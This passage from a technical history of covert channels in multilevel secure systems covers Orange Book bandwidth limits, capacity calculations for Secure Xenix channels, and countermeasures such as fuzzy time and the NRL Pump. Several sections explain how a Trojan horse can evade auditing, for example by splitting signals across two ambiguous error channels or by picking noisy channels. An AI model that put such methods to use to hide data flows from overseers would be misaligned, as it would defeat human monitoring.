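The guideline is based on the claim that slow channels are less of a threat than fast ones. It includes no argument for this and no exception for short secrets such as the 512-bit key.

The guideline then says that, for many types of covert channel, reducing the bandwidth below a certain rate also degrades performance for legitimate users. The rate depends on the channel and the machine's design. It concludes that developers must trade performance against bandwidth. The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the guideline gives no measurements or examples to support the premise. Its recommended reading does include works by Lampson and Lipner, who had both explained why closing such channels might be expensive.

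Even so, this trade-off cannot produce a single limit. If the rate at which performance starts to suffer varies by channel and machine, the sensible limit should vary too, so the guideline's figures need some other basis.

The guideline gives a reason only for the figure of 100 bits per second. It says that many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and that it does not seem appropriate to call a system "secure" if it can leak information as fast as a commonly used device normally displays it. The argument is intuitive, since a spy with such a channel would be almost as well off as one sitting at a terminal. (Mullen's demonstration on Multics, which typed at about the speed of a teletype, probably ran at close to this rate.) But the argument concerns what deserves to be called "secure" and does not consider how much harm a leak would do. It also ties the limit to the terminals of the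 time.

The guideline bases its figure of 1 bit per second on cost. It says that every multilevel system has some relatively slow channels "deeply ingrained in the system design", and that slowing them further could be very expensive. The processor channel fits this description. Cost explains why a standard would have to tolerate some channels, but not why the limit should be 1 bit per second rather than 5 or 0.2. The guideline introduces the number with the words "it is felt", which presents it as a judgement, perhaps a well-informed one.

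The guideline recommends auditing channels that are too fast to accept but impractical to remove. It says that a system can audit their use without harming performance, so that administrators can detect a significant leak and correct it through procedures. The claim about performance is another assertion, and developers of working systems would later find out how practical auditing was. Even a perfect audit trail works differently from a limit, because it leaves the channel open and records that someone may have used it. Its value depends on someone reading the record and acting before too much has leaked. At 100 bits per second, the key in the table leaks in about 5 seconds, which is too fast for an administrator to intervene, although the record might still help to identify the program responsible and prompt the key's owner to change it.

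The figure of 0.1 bits per second has the weakest support. The guideline argues for auditing channels of 1 bit per second or more because eliminating them may be impractical. It then concludes that the trusted computing base should be able to audit channels as slow as 0.1 bits per second, although it describes channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most environments. A safety margin might justify the lower figure, since a developer could underestimate a channel's bandwidth or an attacker could combine several channels, but the guideline mentions neither possibility.

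## Calculating a channel's bandwidth, 1988–1989

The Orange Book left developers to decide how to calculate a covert channel's maximum bandwidth. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, proposed measuring how fast a covert channel leaks by its capacity, as defined by Claude Shannon, the mathematician who worked out how much information a signal can carry. Tsai and Gligor (1988), in *A bandwidth computation model for covert storage channels and its applications*, offered a simple formula for bandwidth that requires only average times. In 1989 Millen adapted a more exact method from Shannon's information theory.

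Gligor's guide explains both methods and applies them to two storage channels in Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix-like system Xenix that IBM developed for a B2 rating. The timings come from an IBM PS/2 Model 80 desktop computer.

### The average-time formula

Sending a bit through a storage channel involves three kinds of work. The sender sets the shared resource, the receiver reads it and puts it back in order if necessary, and the processor switches from one program to the other and back again. Engineers call each switch a context switch. Tsai and Gligor's formula divides the information in one signal by the average time all this takes:

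B = b / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)

Here Ts is the average time to set the resource, Tr is the average time to read and reset it, and Tcs is the time for one context switch. The factor b is the number of bits per signal, which Gligor takes to be 1 in most practical cases.

The first example is the inode table channel. Unix keeps a record called an inode for every file and holds the inodes of files in use in a table of limited size. When the table is full, a program that tries to open a new file gets an error. The sender opens files until only one slot is left. To send a 1, it makes sure the table is full, and to send a 0, it makes sure one slot is free. The receiver then tries to open a file of its own. If the attempt succeeds, the receiver records a 0 and closes the file to free the slot.

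The time for each bit depends on the state in which the last bit left the table. Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds, closing one takes 0.2 and a context switch takes 3. That gives four cases, each of which includes 6 milliseconds for the two context switches:

| Table before | Bit sent | What the programs do | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | Receiver tries to open a file and fails | 18.0 ms |
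| Full | 0 | Sender closes a file; receiver opens one and closes it | 18.4 ms |
| One slot free | 0 | Receiver opens a file and closes it | 18.2 ms |
| One slot free | 1 | Sender opens a file; receiver tries to open one and fails | 30.0 ms |

The sender's part takes no time in two of the four cases, 0.2 milliseconds in another and 12 milliseconds in the last, so its average, Ts, is 3.05 milliseconds. The receiver's part averages 12.1 milliseconds, and the context switches add 6. The average bit therefore takes 21.15 milliseconds, which gives a bandwidth of 1000 / 21.15, or 47.28 bits per second.

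This average treats the four cases as equally common, as they would be if the sender sent 0s and 1s in random order and equal numbers. The two programs could therefore reach 47.28 bits per second without any special encoding, if nothing else slowed them down. The formula does not show whether a cleverer encoding could be faster.

### Why equal numbers of 0s and 1s can be wasteful

A signal with two possible values carries the most information when both are equally likely. But if one value takes longer to send, a sender may send more information per second by using that value less often. Each signal then carries a little less information, but the sender can send more signals in the same time.

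*The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1992) describes a simple case that Millen had studied. The receiver repeatedly sends the computer a request. The reply takes one clock tick if the sender leaves the machine alone, which means 0, and two ticks if the sender interferes, which means 1. If 0s and 1s are equally common, a bit takes 1.5 ticks on average, so the channel carries 0.667 bits per tick.

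To find the maximum, one counts how many different messages fit into a given time. Only one message lasts exactly one tick, namely 0. Two messages last two ticks (00 and 1), and three last three ticks (000, 01 and 10). Any longer message begins either with a 0, which leaves one tick fewer for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves two fewer. If N(t) is the number of messages that last t ticks, then

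N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

The counts run 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ..., and the ratio of each count to the one before soon settles at about 1.618. Each extra tick therefore multiplies the number of possible messages by about 1.618, which gives the channel a capacity of log₂ 1.618, or 0.694, bits per tick. This is about 4% more than the rate with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. *Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) shows that the sender reaches this capacity by sending the fast symbol about 62% of the time. To do so, the sender needs a code that turns the secret into a stream with more 0s than 1s. Gligor notes that exact methods of calculating capacity also help in designing such codes.

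### Millen's method, applied to the inode table

Millen's method counts messages in the same way. In the inode channel, the time for the next bit depends on whether the table is full, so the method needs two counts instead of one.

1. Draw a graph with one circle for "full" and another for "one slot free". Each row of the table above becomes an arrow, which starts at the state before the bit and ends at the state after it. Label the arrow with the time it takes.

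2. Let F(t) be the number of different messages that last exactly t milliseconds and start with a full table, and let S(t) be the number that start with a free slot. From a full table, the next bit is either a 1, which takes 18.0 milliseconds and leaves the table full, or a 0, which takes 18.4 and leaves a slot free. The same reasoning from a free slot gives a second equation:

   F(t) = F(t − 18.0) + S(t − 18.4)

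   S(t) = S(t − 18.2) + F(t − 30.0)

3. Over long times both counts grow by a constant factor x every millisecond, so replace F(t) with A·x^t and S(t) with B·x^t, where A and B are constants. Dividing by x^t leaves

   A·(1 − x^(−18.0)) − B·x^(−18.4) = 0

   −A·x^(−30.0) + B·(1 − x^(−18.2)) = 0

4. These equations always hold if A and B are both zero, which would mean that there are no messages. They have another solution only if their determinant (the product of the two terms in brackets minus the product of the other two coefficients) is zero:

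   (1 − x^(−18.0)) × (1 − x^(−18.2)) − x^(−48.4) = 0

5. Take the largest x that solves this equation, because the fastest growth eventually outweighs any other. The capacity is log₂ x bits per millisecond.

A computer can find x by trial. Gligor narrows the search by noting that log₂ x must lie between 0 and 1/18, since no bit takes less than 18 milliseconds. The answer is x = 1.03356. With that value the two brackets are about 0.448 and 0.452, and their product, 0.202, equals the last term, as it should. The capacity is 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second. (A scanned copy of the guide shows the root with an extra zero, as 1.003356346, which would give less than 5 bits per second. The capacity beside it is correct.)

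The derivation has a small mathematical gap because the counts do not grow smoothly. For example, no combination of these signals lasts exactly 19 milliseconds, so F(19) is zero. Moskowitz and Miller note that Shannon's original definition of capacity fails for many channels for this reason. They show that the largest root still gives the right answer under a corrected definition.

For this channel, the more exact method adds less than 1% to the informal estimate, because three of the four times are almost equal. The time used for failed attempts to open a file could matter more. Gligor writes that a failed attempt always takes less time than a successful one, but he uses 12 milliseconds for both. If failures are quicker, both of his bandwidth figures are too low.

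### The upgraded directory channel and a wrong figure

The second example is a channel that works because Unix does not delete a directory with files in it. Gligor calls it the upgraded directory channel because the directory has a higher classification than the one that contains it. A file in the directory means 1, and an empty directory means 0. The receiver tries to delete the directory, and if it succeeds, it has to create the directory again for the next bit.

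Deleting an empty directory takes 180 milliseconds and creating one takes 260. The sender needs 30 milliseconds to create a file and 22 to remove it. A failed attempt to delete a directory takes 3,020 milliseconds, perhaps because someone had deliberately put a delay of about three seconds there, though the guide does not explain the figure. With the context switches, the four times are:

| Directory before | Bit sent | Total time |
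|---|---|---|
| Contains a file | 1 | 3,026 ms |
| Contains a file | 0 | 468 ms |
| Empty | 0 | 446 ms |
| Empty | 1 | 3,056 ms |

The average is 1,749 milliseconds, so the informal formula gives 0.572 bits per second. For the capacity, the guide gives 0.512.

The two figures cannot both be right. A sender who uses 0s and 1s equally often would achieve 0.572 bits per second, and capacity is the highest rate any code can achieve, so the capacity must be at least 0.572. A few pages later, Gligor himself writes that Millen's method gives the higher figure when 0s and 1s take very different times to send.

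Recomputing the example shows where the error lies. The condition for x is

(1 − x^(−3026)) × (1 − x^(−446)) − x^(−3524) = 0

and its largest root is x = 1.00051598, which is exactly the root in the guide. But 1000 × log₂ 1.00051598 is 0.744, so the mistake must have come in the last step. Taking the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm gives 0.516, which is close to 0.512 but does not match it, so the cause remains unclear. The surrounding text has other signs of haste. It lists the time to open a file where it should have the time to delete a directory, apparently left over from the inode example.

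The timings themselves are probably sound. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, gives the same times for these operations, apart from creating a directory, which his table omits. (Shieh had worked on Secure Xenix.)

The correct capacity is 30% above the informal estimate because a 1 takes about three seconds and a 0 takes less than half a second. The sender therefore gets the highest rate by sending 0s about 79% of the time. Each signal then carries about 0.73 bits instead of 1, but takes an average of 0.99 seconds instead of 1.75. A receiver who knows the code can still recover the full message.

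The arithmetic error probably made no practical difference for this channel, because 0.512 and 0.744 both fall in the Orange Book guideline's band between 0.1 and 1 bit per second. But the true capacity is 45% higher than the figure in the guide. With the same proportional error, a channel with a real capacity of 1.2 bits per second would be rated at 0.83 and appear to be within the limit. The informal method could cause the same problem even with correct arithmetic. If the times for 0s and 1s were as unequal as they are here, a channel with an informal estimate of 0.8 bits per second would have a capacity of about 1.04.

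Such errors matter more on faster machines. If every operation took 30% less time, the directory channel would carry 1.06 bits per second, but scaling up the guide's figure would give 0.73. Moskowitz and Miller warn more generally that a slight difference in an estimate can quickly become a large error as computers speed up.

Moskowitz and Miller also found a similar mistake in print. Mathur and Keefe had analysed a database channel with signals of 4 and 5 time units and calculated a capacity of 217.59 bits per second for a unit of one millisecond. Moskowitz and Miller got 223.18 and attributed the error to rounding. The informal rate would have exposed this error too, since using the two signals equally often already gives 1000 / 4.5, or 222.2 bits per second.

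Gligor prefers Millen's method to the informal one partly because it finds the maximum bandwidth. It also requires the analyst to draw a graph, and so to write out each step the two programs take to use the channel, which keeps analysts from making different assumptions about the time needed to reset it. He suggests the method for class A1, where the Orange Book requires formal methods, and would accept other methods based on information theory case by case. For the lower classes, the standard allowed "engineering estimation", so a developer could use the simpler formula.

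### Worst-case assumptions

Both methods give the bandwidth a sender and receiver could achieve under ideal conditions, with no noise garbling the signal and no other programs running. Other programs slow a channel, by up to about 75% in Tsai and Gligor's analysis, but a developer cannot count on this because the machine may be a single-user workstation or a shared computer that is idle at night.

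A Trojan horse's author would not necessarily have to design a new code to cope with noise, either. Moskowitz and Miller added random delays to the channel with one-tick and two-tick replies, which lowered its capacity, to zero in the extreme case. But a sender who kept using 62% one-tick replies, the best mix without noise, came close to the remaining capacity at every level of noise.

The methods also assume that synchronization takes no time. The two programs do spend time synchronizing, but they agree on the procedure privately, so an analyst cannot predict how long it takes. Leaving that time out makes the bandwidth estimate higher, and it is safer to err high when limiting leaks.

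The analyst must also assume that the programs use the fastest operations available. Gligor estimates that in Unix, between ten and forty operations can change or reveal a typical channel's shared variable. The analyst has to check that the fastest one can actually be used in the channel. According to Shieh, the Unix operation *chsize* takes 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 to shrink it. Only shrinking the file changes the amount of free disk space, so a sender who signals through that variable has to use the slower operation. An analyst who used the 0.4-millisecond figure would greatly overestimate the channel's speed and might then slow the whole system down unnecessarily.

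A context switch is hard to time because each switch changes the conditions for the next. Gligor therefore recommends running very few programs, repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value. The results also depend on the processor, disk, caches and amount of memory, so developers should record the configuration, which evaluators need to repeat the measurements and check the estimate.

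Real channels tend to be slower than calculated. Shieh reports that noise and load from other users kept the highest measured rates below the estimates. For many channels that work by exhausting a resource, the test programs leaked nothing, because using up the resource slowed the machine so much that no information could get through within a second. For these channels, Shieh suggests timing only how long the system takes to return the exhaustion error, which still gives an upper limit on bandwidth.

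### More than two signals

The worst-case assumptions do not cover everything that could make a channel faster. Both Secure Xenix examples use two signals, a 0 and a 1. If the sender can produce more than two, the calculated capacity may be far too low.

In the database channel, the receiver performs four operations and times them, and the sender either delays them by one unit or does not. Moskowitz and Miller considered a sender that could also delay them by two units, three units and so on. As the number of possible delays grows, the capacity approaches a limit of 464.96 bits per second, more than twice the capacity with two signals. Mathur and Keefe had argued that two signals of the shortest possible duration gave the maximum capacity.

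Shieh makes a similar point about process identifiers, the numbers that Unix gives to running programs. In the systems he describes, each new program gets the next number in sequence. The sender can start several programs, and the receiver learns how many by seeing how far the numbers have advanced. By starting anywhere from zero to seven programs, the sender can transmit three bits at once. Suppose starting each program takes 1 millisecond and the rest of the exchange takes 50. Sending one bit at a time then transmits about 20 bits per second. Sending three bits at a time takes at most 57 milliseconds per exchange, or at least 52 bits per second.

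The gain has a limit, because every extra bit doubles the number of values the sender needs, so the longest signals become very slow. The best number of bits per signal depends on how long the rest of the exchange takes compared with starting one program. Shieh argues that a graph with a few fixed states does not suit this kind of channel, because the sender could start any number of programs up to the system's limit. A graph with two states, "started a program" and "did not", would give the exact capacity for a sender who used only those two signals, but a sender who used more values could exceed it.

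## What it took to meet the limits in working systems, 1984–1999

The engineers on Multics had to turn the guideline's numbers into instructions for people working on a real system. In a bulletin to the project, Loepere (1984), in *Covert Channel Analysis*, sorted channels into four bands and listed the acceptable responses to each. (This is the bulletin that called the file lock and the full disk "classic" channels.)

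| Bandwidth | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Remove the channel, or slow it into a lower band |
| 10 to 100 | Remove it, slow it, or audit attempts to use it |
| 1 to 10 | Remove it, slow it, audit it, or describe it in the security administrator's manual |
| Under 1 | Ignore it |

This policy is laxer than the Orange Book's guideline in one respect. The guideline called for systems to be able to audit channels down to 0.1 bits per second, whereas Multics engineers could simply document a channel of 5 bits per second. But Loepere wrote that limiting covert channels was a B2 requirement, although the standard sets no numeric limit. So at least one manufacturer's engineers treated the figures as more than advice.

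To find the channels, several people who knew the system's internals met and proposed ways to misuse each mechanism, while the others told them "how stupid the ideas are". The team then checked whether each surviving idea worked and estimated its bandwidth. The bulletin gives no results for particular Multics channels and leaves repairs to later change requests.

### Separate shares

Loepere considered exhaustible resources, such as disk space, by far the most common source of covert channels. The usual fix was partitioning, which gives each program or classification level its own share. If every program has a disk quota, and the quotas add up to no more than the disk can hold, one program cannot detect that another has used up its quota. An administrator could also reserve a whole disk for data of a single classification.

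The overhead of dividing a resource among security levels depends on the resource. Divided memory may sit partly unused, but Gligor points out that dividing names adds much less overhead. Unix programs exchange messages through named objects, and a system can give each level its own set of names without slowing down much. Keeping separate accounts for each level is also fairly easy, and it removes a channel that resembles Lampson's bill.

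A system cannot divide the wires that connect its processors to memory, but it can make programs of different security levels use them at different times. Gligor describes a mode in which processors can run programs simultaneously only if the programs have the same level. If four processors have four programs waiting, each at a different level, three of the processors stand idle. An administrator could reduce this idle time by switching the mode on only when it was needed.

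The most extreme form of partitioning is a separate computer for each level, with no connection between them. Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann, in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, accept that this arrangement has no covert channels but consider it inconvenient, because people have to carry or retype data between machines. They wanted single-level processors to share specially built disk drives and network units that could handle several levels. According to Millen, nobody built their system for sharing data, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up the "comforting cliche" that it was impossible.

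### Delays that honest users rarely notice

Where sharing was unavoidable, developers could slow a channel down. One of the simplest remedies Millen had seen in use was a setting that delayed every request a program made to the operating system by a chosen number of milliseconds. An administrator could lower a channel's rate as far as desired, but this slowed everything else down too.

Limiting the inode table channel on Secure Xenix to one bit per second would severely slow ordinary programs. A program signals through this channel by filling the table of open files, which takes an average of two requests and about 21 milliseconds per bit. To reach one bit per second, the system would have to delay every request by nearly half a second, so an ordinary program that made a thousand requests would take eight minutes longer.

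A better method is to delay only the error message. The inode channel works because the receiver sometimes fails to open a file, an error programs rarely get in normal use. Honest users hardly notice the delay, but it slows the channel whenever the sender transmits a 1.

Choosing the length of the wait is harder than it looks. By the average-time formula, a delay of just under 2 seconds brings the channel down to 1 bit per second. But a 0 still takes only about 18 milliseconds, so the sender can use mostly 0s and save the slow 1s for a few well-chosen places. If D is the delay in milliseconds, Millen's equation for this channel becomes

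(1 − x^(−(18.0 + D))) × (1 − x^(−18.2)) − x^(−(48.4 + D)) = 0

With the 2-second delay, the capacity is still about 2.5 bits per second. Lowering it to 1 bit per second takes a delay of about 6.3 seconds, and the best code then uses a 1 only about once in eighty signals. A developer who relied on the simpler formula would therefore have set a delay less than a third as long as necessary. Gligor warns in general terms that the two methods give significantly different results when developers delay some operations and not others.

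The delay also has to cover every way of using the channel. Gligor traces one variable in Unix's file records and finds nine routes to it through five operations. Developers could put a separate delay in each operation and keep each one as short as possible. But the code at that level cannot always identify which channel a program is using, because creating a file can produce the same error whichever of two tables is full. Developers could instead put the delay in the few low-level functions that all the routes share. Its length then has to suit the fastest route, so the delay on slower routes is longer than necessary.

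Loepere adds that the system must not wait by running an empty loop, which would occupy the processor and slow everyone down. Gligor recommends making delays adjustable, since a delay that is long enough on one computer may be too short on a faster one.

### Random numbers and noise

Delays do not suit every channel. In the process identifier channel, a receiver watches for gaps in the numbers Unix gives to new programs. Gligor estimates that this channel can run at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Starting programs is routine, so delaying it would slow down all users all the time.

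The remedy is to pick each number at random from the unused ones. The gaps then reveal almost nothing about what the sender has done. Gligor says this can reduce the bandwidth to a negligible level with negligible overhead, provided there are enough numbers to choose from. If there are too few, the system may also have to delay the operations that read them.

Loepere suggested the same for disk space, where a predictable order of allocation reveals whether someone else has just taken a block. He also proposed making some of the system's answers less precise, which limits the information in each answer without slowing the answers. If a program asks for the color of a falling leaf, he wrote, the system might answer "orange" and not distinguish "burnt amber" from "rust". A program that sees free disk space as one of sixteen levels gets up to 4 bits from each reading, while one that sees only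 "plenty" or "little" gets at most 1.

These remedies cause little disruption because hardly anyone needs the exact number or color. Noise is more disruptive when it interferes with something people use. One way to add noise was to run decoy programs that got in between the sender and receiver and changed the shared resource at random. Even the full 75% reduction in Tsai and Gligor's analysis would cut the inode channel only from about 48 bits per second to 12, which is still twelve times the guideline's figure for most environments. The decoys also use processor time, which slows down legitimate programs.

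Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, worked out the effect of noise on a covert channel in a secure database that keeps copies of less classified data at higher levels. When a low-level user wants to change an item, every user with a copy votes, and the change goes through only if all of them accept it. A trusted program collects the votes and reports only the result. A Trojan horse at a high level can send a 1 by voting no and a 0 by voting yes. A 1 always arrives correctly, but a 0 is received as a 1 if any other user votes no.

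The system could therefore obscure the signal by raising the chance p that any given user votes no. Suppose there are thirteen users besides the sender and receiver. A 0 arrives correctly with probability q = (1 − p)^13, and the capacity per attempt is

C = log₂(1 + q × (1 − q)^((1 − q)/q)).

When there is no Trojan horse, all fifteen users must vote yes for an update to succeed, so an honest user needs an average of 1/(1 − p)^15 attempts. The formulas give these values:

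| Chance of a "no" from each user | Channel capacity, bits per attempt | Average attempts per honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.147 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 28 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

By the time the channel has lost all but about a two-hundredth of its capacity, the database is almost useless.

Noise also does not stop a patient spy. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a channel that delivers one signal every thousand seconds, each with a 25% chance of being wrong. By repeatedly sending the answer to a yes-or-no question, a Trojan horse can make the receiver 99% sure of it in about five hours.

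### Fuzzy time on the VAX

In the 1980s the Digital Equipment Corporation set out to build a system that could earn an A1 rating. Karger, Zurko and colleagues described it in 1990 in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. Like KVM/370, the system divided one machine into several simulated computers, each with its own classification. Each could run either of two existing operating systems with relatively few changes. About forty engineers and managers used the system on a typical day.

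The kernel faced channels that came directly from the hardware. In a machine with several processors, all of them share a set of wires to memory, called a bus. A sender on one processor can flood the bus with requests or leave it quiet, and a receiver on another can tell which by timing its own requests. *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* (Gray, 1993) gives the channel's speed as more than 1,000 bits per second. The operating system cannot put a delay on this channel in the usual way, because programs can read memory without going through the operating system each time.

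Wei-Ming Hu, a Digital engineer, developed fuzzy time to counter such channels by making every clock available to a program noisy. On the VAX kernel, the clock advanced at irregular intervals that averaged 20 milliseconds. A program could also have timed itself by the arrival of data from a disk, so the kernel held back such events until the next tick. A receiver that could once distinguish signals lasting a fraction of a millisecond now needed much longer ones.

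Citing Hu, Gligor reports that the method reduces overall system performance by 5–6% and considers it practical even where speed matters. Programs that need precise timing, such as those that control machinery, would be affected more.

The remaining leak was slower but not slow. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, used a mathematical model with the kernel's 20-millisecond average and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, which works out at one bit per tick. That is half the rate the Orange Book called "high" and fifty times the rate it found acceptable in most environments. Trostle suggested redesigning the scheduler, among other changes, to close or reduce the channel. This was a prediction from a model, not a measurement on a VAX, and Gray found that the capacity of the bus channel under fuzzy time depends on what one assumes about the machine's environment.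 (By 2011 it was also unclear whether the method suited newer processors with built-in cycle counters, as Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, noted.)

Fuzzy time does little against the disk-arm channel, because the receiver needs no clock to see which of two requests finishes first. Paul Karger and John Wray published an analysis of such channels in 1991, and Karger, Mason and colleagues patented a countermeasure in *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*. In principle, a system can hide which request finished first by returning results in the order the program requested them. The arm's position still affects when the first result arrives, so the system must also blur the timing.

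### The Pump

Some covert channels come from messages that honest users need. A multilevel system allows information to move from a low level to a high one, but the low-level sender usually wants to know that it arrived. The acknowledgement travels from high to low, the forbidden direction, and a Trojan horse at the high level can leak information by choosing when to send it.

Moskowitz and Kang illustrate the problem with a payroll. A low-level program asks a high-level program to calculate the week's pay, then resets everyone's hours to zero. The low-level program must not reset the hours until the high-level program has read them, so the obvious design makes it wait for the reply "done". To close the covert channel this reply creates, an earlier proposal sent an empty reply at once and blocked the real one. The database would keep old versions of the hours for the high-level program to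 read later. But the low-level program could not tell whether its request had arrived, and the database might run out of room and delete the old hours too early. People could then get the wrong pay.

In 1993 Kang and Moskowitz, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), proposed a trusted go-between that became known as the NRL Pump. It works like this:

1. The low-level program sends a message to the Pump, which stores it.
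2. The Pump delivers the message to the high-level program and deletes its own copy once that program acknowledges receipt.
3. The Pump acknowledges the message to the low-level program after a random delay, which it bases partly on a moving average of how long the high-level program has recently taken to respond.

If the Pump acknowledged every message immediately, a fast sender would fill the Pump's storage whenever the high-level program fell behind. The sender would then have to wait for space, and a Trojan horse could signal by letting the storage fill up. The moving average keeps the sender at roughly the pace the high-level program can manage, so it also keeps the system efficient.

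The average still carries a little information. If a Trojan horse responds slowly for long enough, the low-level program's acknowledgements gradually slow down too, but the random delays make the change hard to detect quickly. Moskowitz and Kang, who designed the Pump, call it "quasi-secure". They claim that it does not reduce performance when both programs work at about the same speed, and that even a very short message is hard to leak in a short time.

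### Why auditing disappointed

The Orange Book's guideline recommended auditing channels that were impractical to close and said that auditing would not hurt performance. Loepere found that this was true only for some channels, such as the full-disk channel, where failed requests for space are rare enough to stand out in the log. All programs constantly fetch pages from disk, so auditing the page channel that Mullen had demonstrated on Multics would fill the log with innocent events and could make the system "uselessly slow".

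Even a complete log might not identify a leak. Gligor explains that audit records at the time listed the program, the object, their classifications, the type of operation and whether it succeeded, but not which shared variable the operation had changed or revealed. A failed operation sometimes identifies the variable, because the error matches only one channel. A successful operation may have sent a bit, received a bit or done nothing unusual. Developers could add the missing detail to the records, but many operations affect several variables, so an auditor might still not know which one was used for the leak.

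In 1990 Shieh and Gligor showed, using Secure Xenix, how a spy could exploit this ambiguity. Suppose opening a file can fail because either of two tables is full. The sender fills one table to send a 1 and the other to send a 0. An auditor who checks the first table's channel finds only 1s, and one who checks the second's finds only 0s. A constant signal is the only pattern an auditor can safely dismiss as noise, yet the order of the two errors spells out the message. Shieh and Gligor also proposed remedies, which required the system to keep more information.

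If auditors discovered a leak, they could estimate its speed but might never learn what had leaked, because the Trojan horse could encrypt the data before sending it. Gligor considered auditing impractical for channels that use shared hardware, such as the bus.

Auditing was supposed to deter spies as well as catch them. But the standard required only that a system be able to audit, so a site could leave auditing off. Gligor also thought a spy might choose one of the noisy identifier channels over the noiseless directory channel, because auditors were less likely to identify the use of a noisy channel correctly.

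### How many systems, and how many leaks

Only about ten products had earned a B2 rating or higher by 1999, counting later versions of the same product separately. Multics and Trusted Xenix (the successor to Secure Xenix) reached B2, and Honeywell's SCOMP reached A1. Several of the others were network components, not general-purpose computers.

Digital never sold the VAX kernel. When Karger and colleagues described it, the kernel was in the design analysis phase of its A1 evaluation, but they called it a research effort and wrote that Digital made no commitment to sell it. Their paper predates any final decision, so it does not give the reason, but its account of the design suggests two likely ones. Digital had rejected an alternative design partly because the upkeep would cost too much for "the limited market" for A1 systems, and partly because the US government would probably restrict its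 export. Both problems would have applied to the finished kernel too. The kernel also needed changes to the processor's internal instructions and did not run on three of Digital's VAX models.

It is hard to establish how closely the rated systems kept to the guideline. Developers had to give the evaluators their bandwidth figures, but the published papers contain few figures for finished products. For instance, the rate of about 48 bits per second for Secure Xenix's inode channel is from before any delay was added. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* concluded in 1992 that every practical multilevel system still contained many covert channels. Developers typically left all the timing channels in place because removing them would have made the system impractical. Proctor and Neumann suspected an unspoken assumption, which they called "clearly fallacious", that a channel too hard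 for a developer to remove must also be too hard for a spy to use.

It is also unclear how often anyone used these channels to steal secrets. Millen wrote in 1999 that the question of whether anyone had done so went unanswered for many years because the subject was sensitive. At a workshop, someone asked Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, and he answered "Yes". Millen gives no date, system or culprit, and there appears to be no publicly documented case of a spy using a covert channel to take classified data from a multilevel system. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such leaks were rare, since a Trojan horse that used a channel nobody could audit would have left no record.

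## Why a fixed rate was judged the wrong measure, 1992–2009

In the US government's own guide to covert channel analysis, Gligor criticizes the Orange Book's numbers. He treats 0.1 bits per second as a lower limit, below which a channel is acceptable, and 1 bit per second as an upper limit, above which developers should remove the channel or slow it down. He writes that these values "are not justified based on any specific policy". By 1999 Millen found it hard to consider even 100 bits per second high, because some hardware channels ran at thousands of bits per second and designers could hardly avoid them.

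Gligor thought the guideline's intent was sound, but he objected that the harm a channel can do depends on where people use the computer, which neither its developer nor its evaluators know in advance.

### Satellite images and a session key

Gligor's first example is a site that processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 points at 8 bits per point, or about 2.1 million bits, and a job may include up to 10,000 images. Suppose the computer has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate the Orange Book called "high". A Trojan horse would need about 200 seconds to leak one image, so it could leak about 18 in an hour, less than 0.2% of a 10,000-image job. Gligor calls this threat negligible and adds that a sizable leak would take so long that auditors would very probably notice it. He writes that the lower limit at this site could be 10,000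 bits per second or more.

This depends on somebody reading the audit records. If nobody did, all 10,000 images would leak in about 24 days. It also assumes that no image matters much more than another, because a Trojan horse that could recognize the one important image would need less than four minutes to leak it. Gligor makes an exception for information about where the images came from, which may have a higher classification, and suggests handling it with trusted software.

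At his other site, programs generate 64-bit encryption keys that each last for one login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, the slowest that the guideline had anything to say about, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The spy could then use it for most of the session, and auditors would have little time to notice. Gligor suggests an upper limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes almost nine hours to leak and the session is over first. (This works only if an old key is worthless. A spy who had recorded the encrypted messages could still read them the next day.)

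The limits for the two sites differ by a factor of five million, so one number could not have suited both.

Even at a single site, a slower channel can be more dangerous than a faster one. The processor channel might run at 5 to 300 bits per second on a fast workstation of the time, and the directory channel in Secure Xenix at less than 1. But Gligor considers the directory channel much easier to use, because other programs do not disturb it and the spy need not control the scheduler. The acceptable rate also depends on the range of classifications on the machine. Gligor thinks that 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable on a B2 machine that holds only Secret and Top Secret data and cannot leak to anyone below Secret.

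He therefore wanted the official who approved each installation to set its limits after studying the threats there. Developers would supply delays that administrators could adjust. This leaves the decision to the people who know the data, but it gives developers no target to design for. Someone at each site must also estimate how long a secret stays valuable and how soon an auditor would look, and the guide offers only examples of how to do this.

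### Many channels, and channels that run out

A limit on each channel also doesn't account for a spy combining several. Gligor distinguishes two ways to do this. In serial aggregation, the sender sets several signals before handing the processor to the receiver, which reads them all. For example, a Trojan horse could fill or empty a whole row of directories. The two programs then switch back and forth once for the whole group instead of once per bit.

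Aggregation can save a lot of the time spent switching between programs. In Secure Xenix's inode channel, sending a bit took 21.15 milliseconds on average, including 6 milliseconds of switching. Gligor suggests approximating the effect of aggregation by setting the switching time to zero. For the inode channel, that leaves 15.15 milliseconds per bit and raises the rate from about 47 to 66 bits per second.

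In parallel aggregation, several sender-receiver pairs run at once on different processors, and the analyst adds up their rates. Four pairs with those timings would pass about 264 bits per second. The senders have to coordinate, but they can do so openly because they all run at the same security level and the system permits messages between them. The same is true of the receivers.

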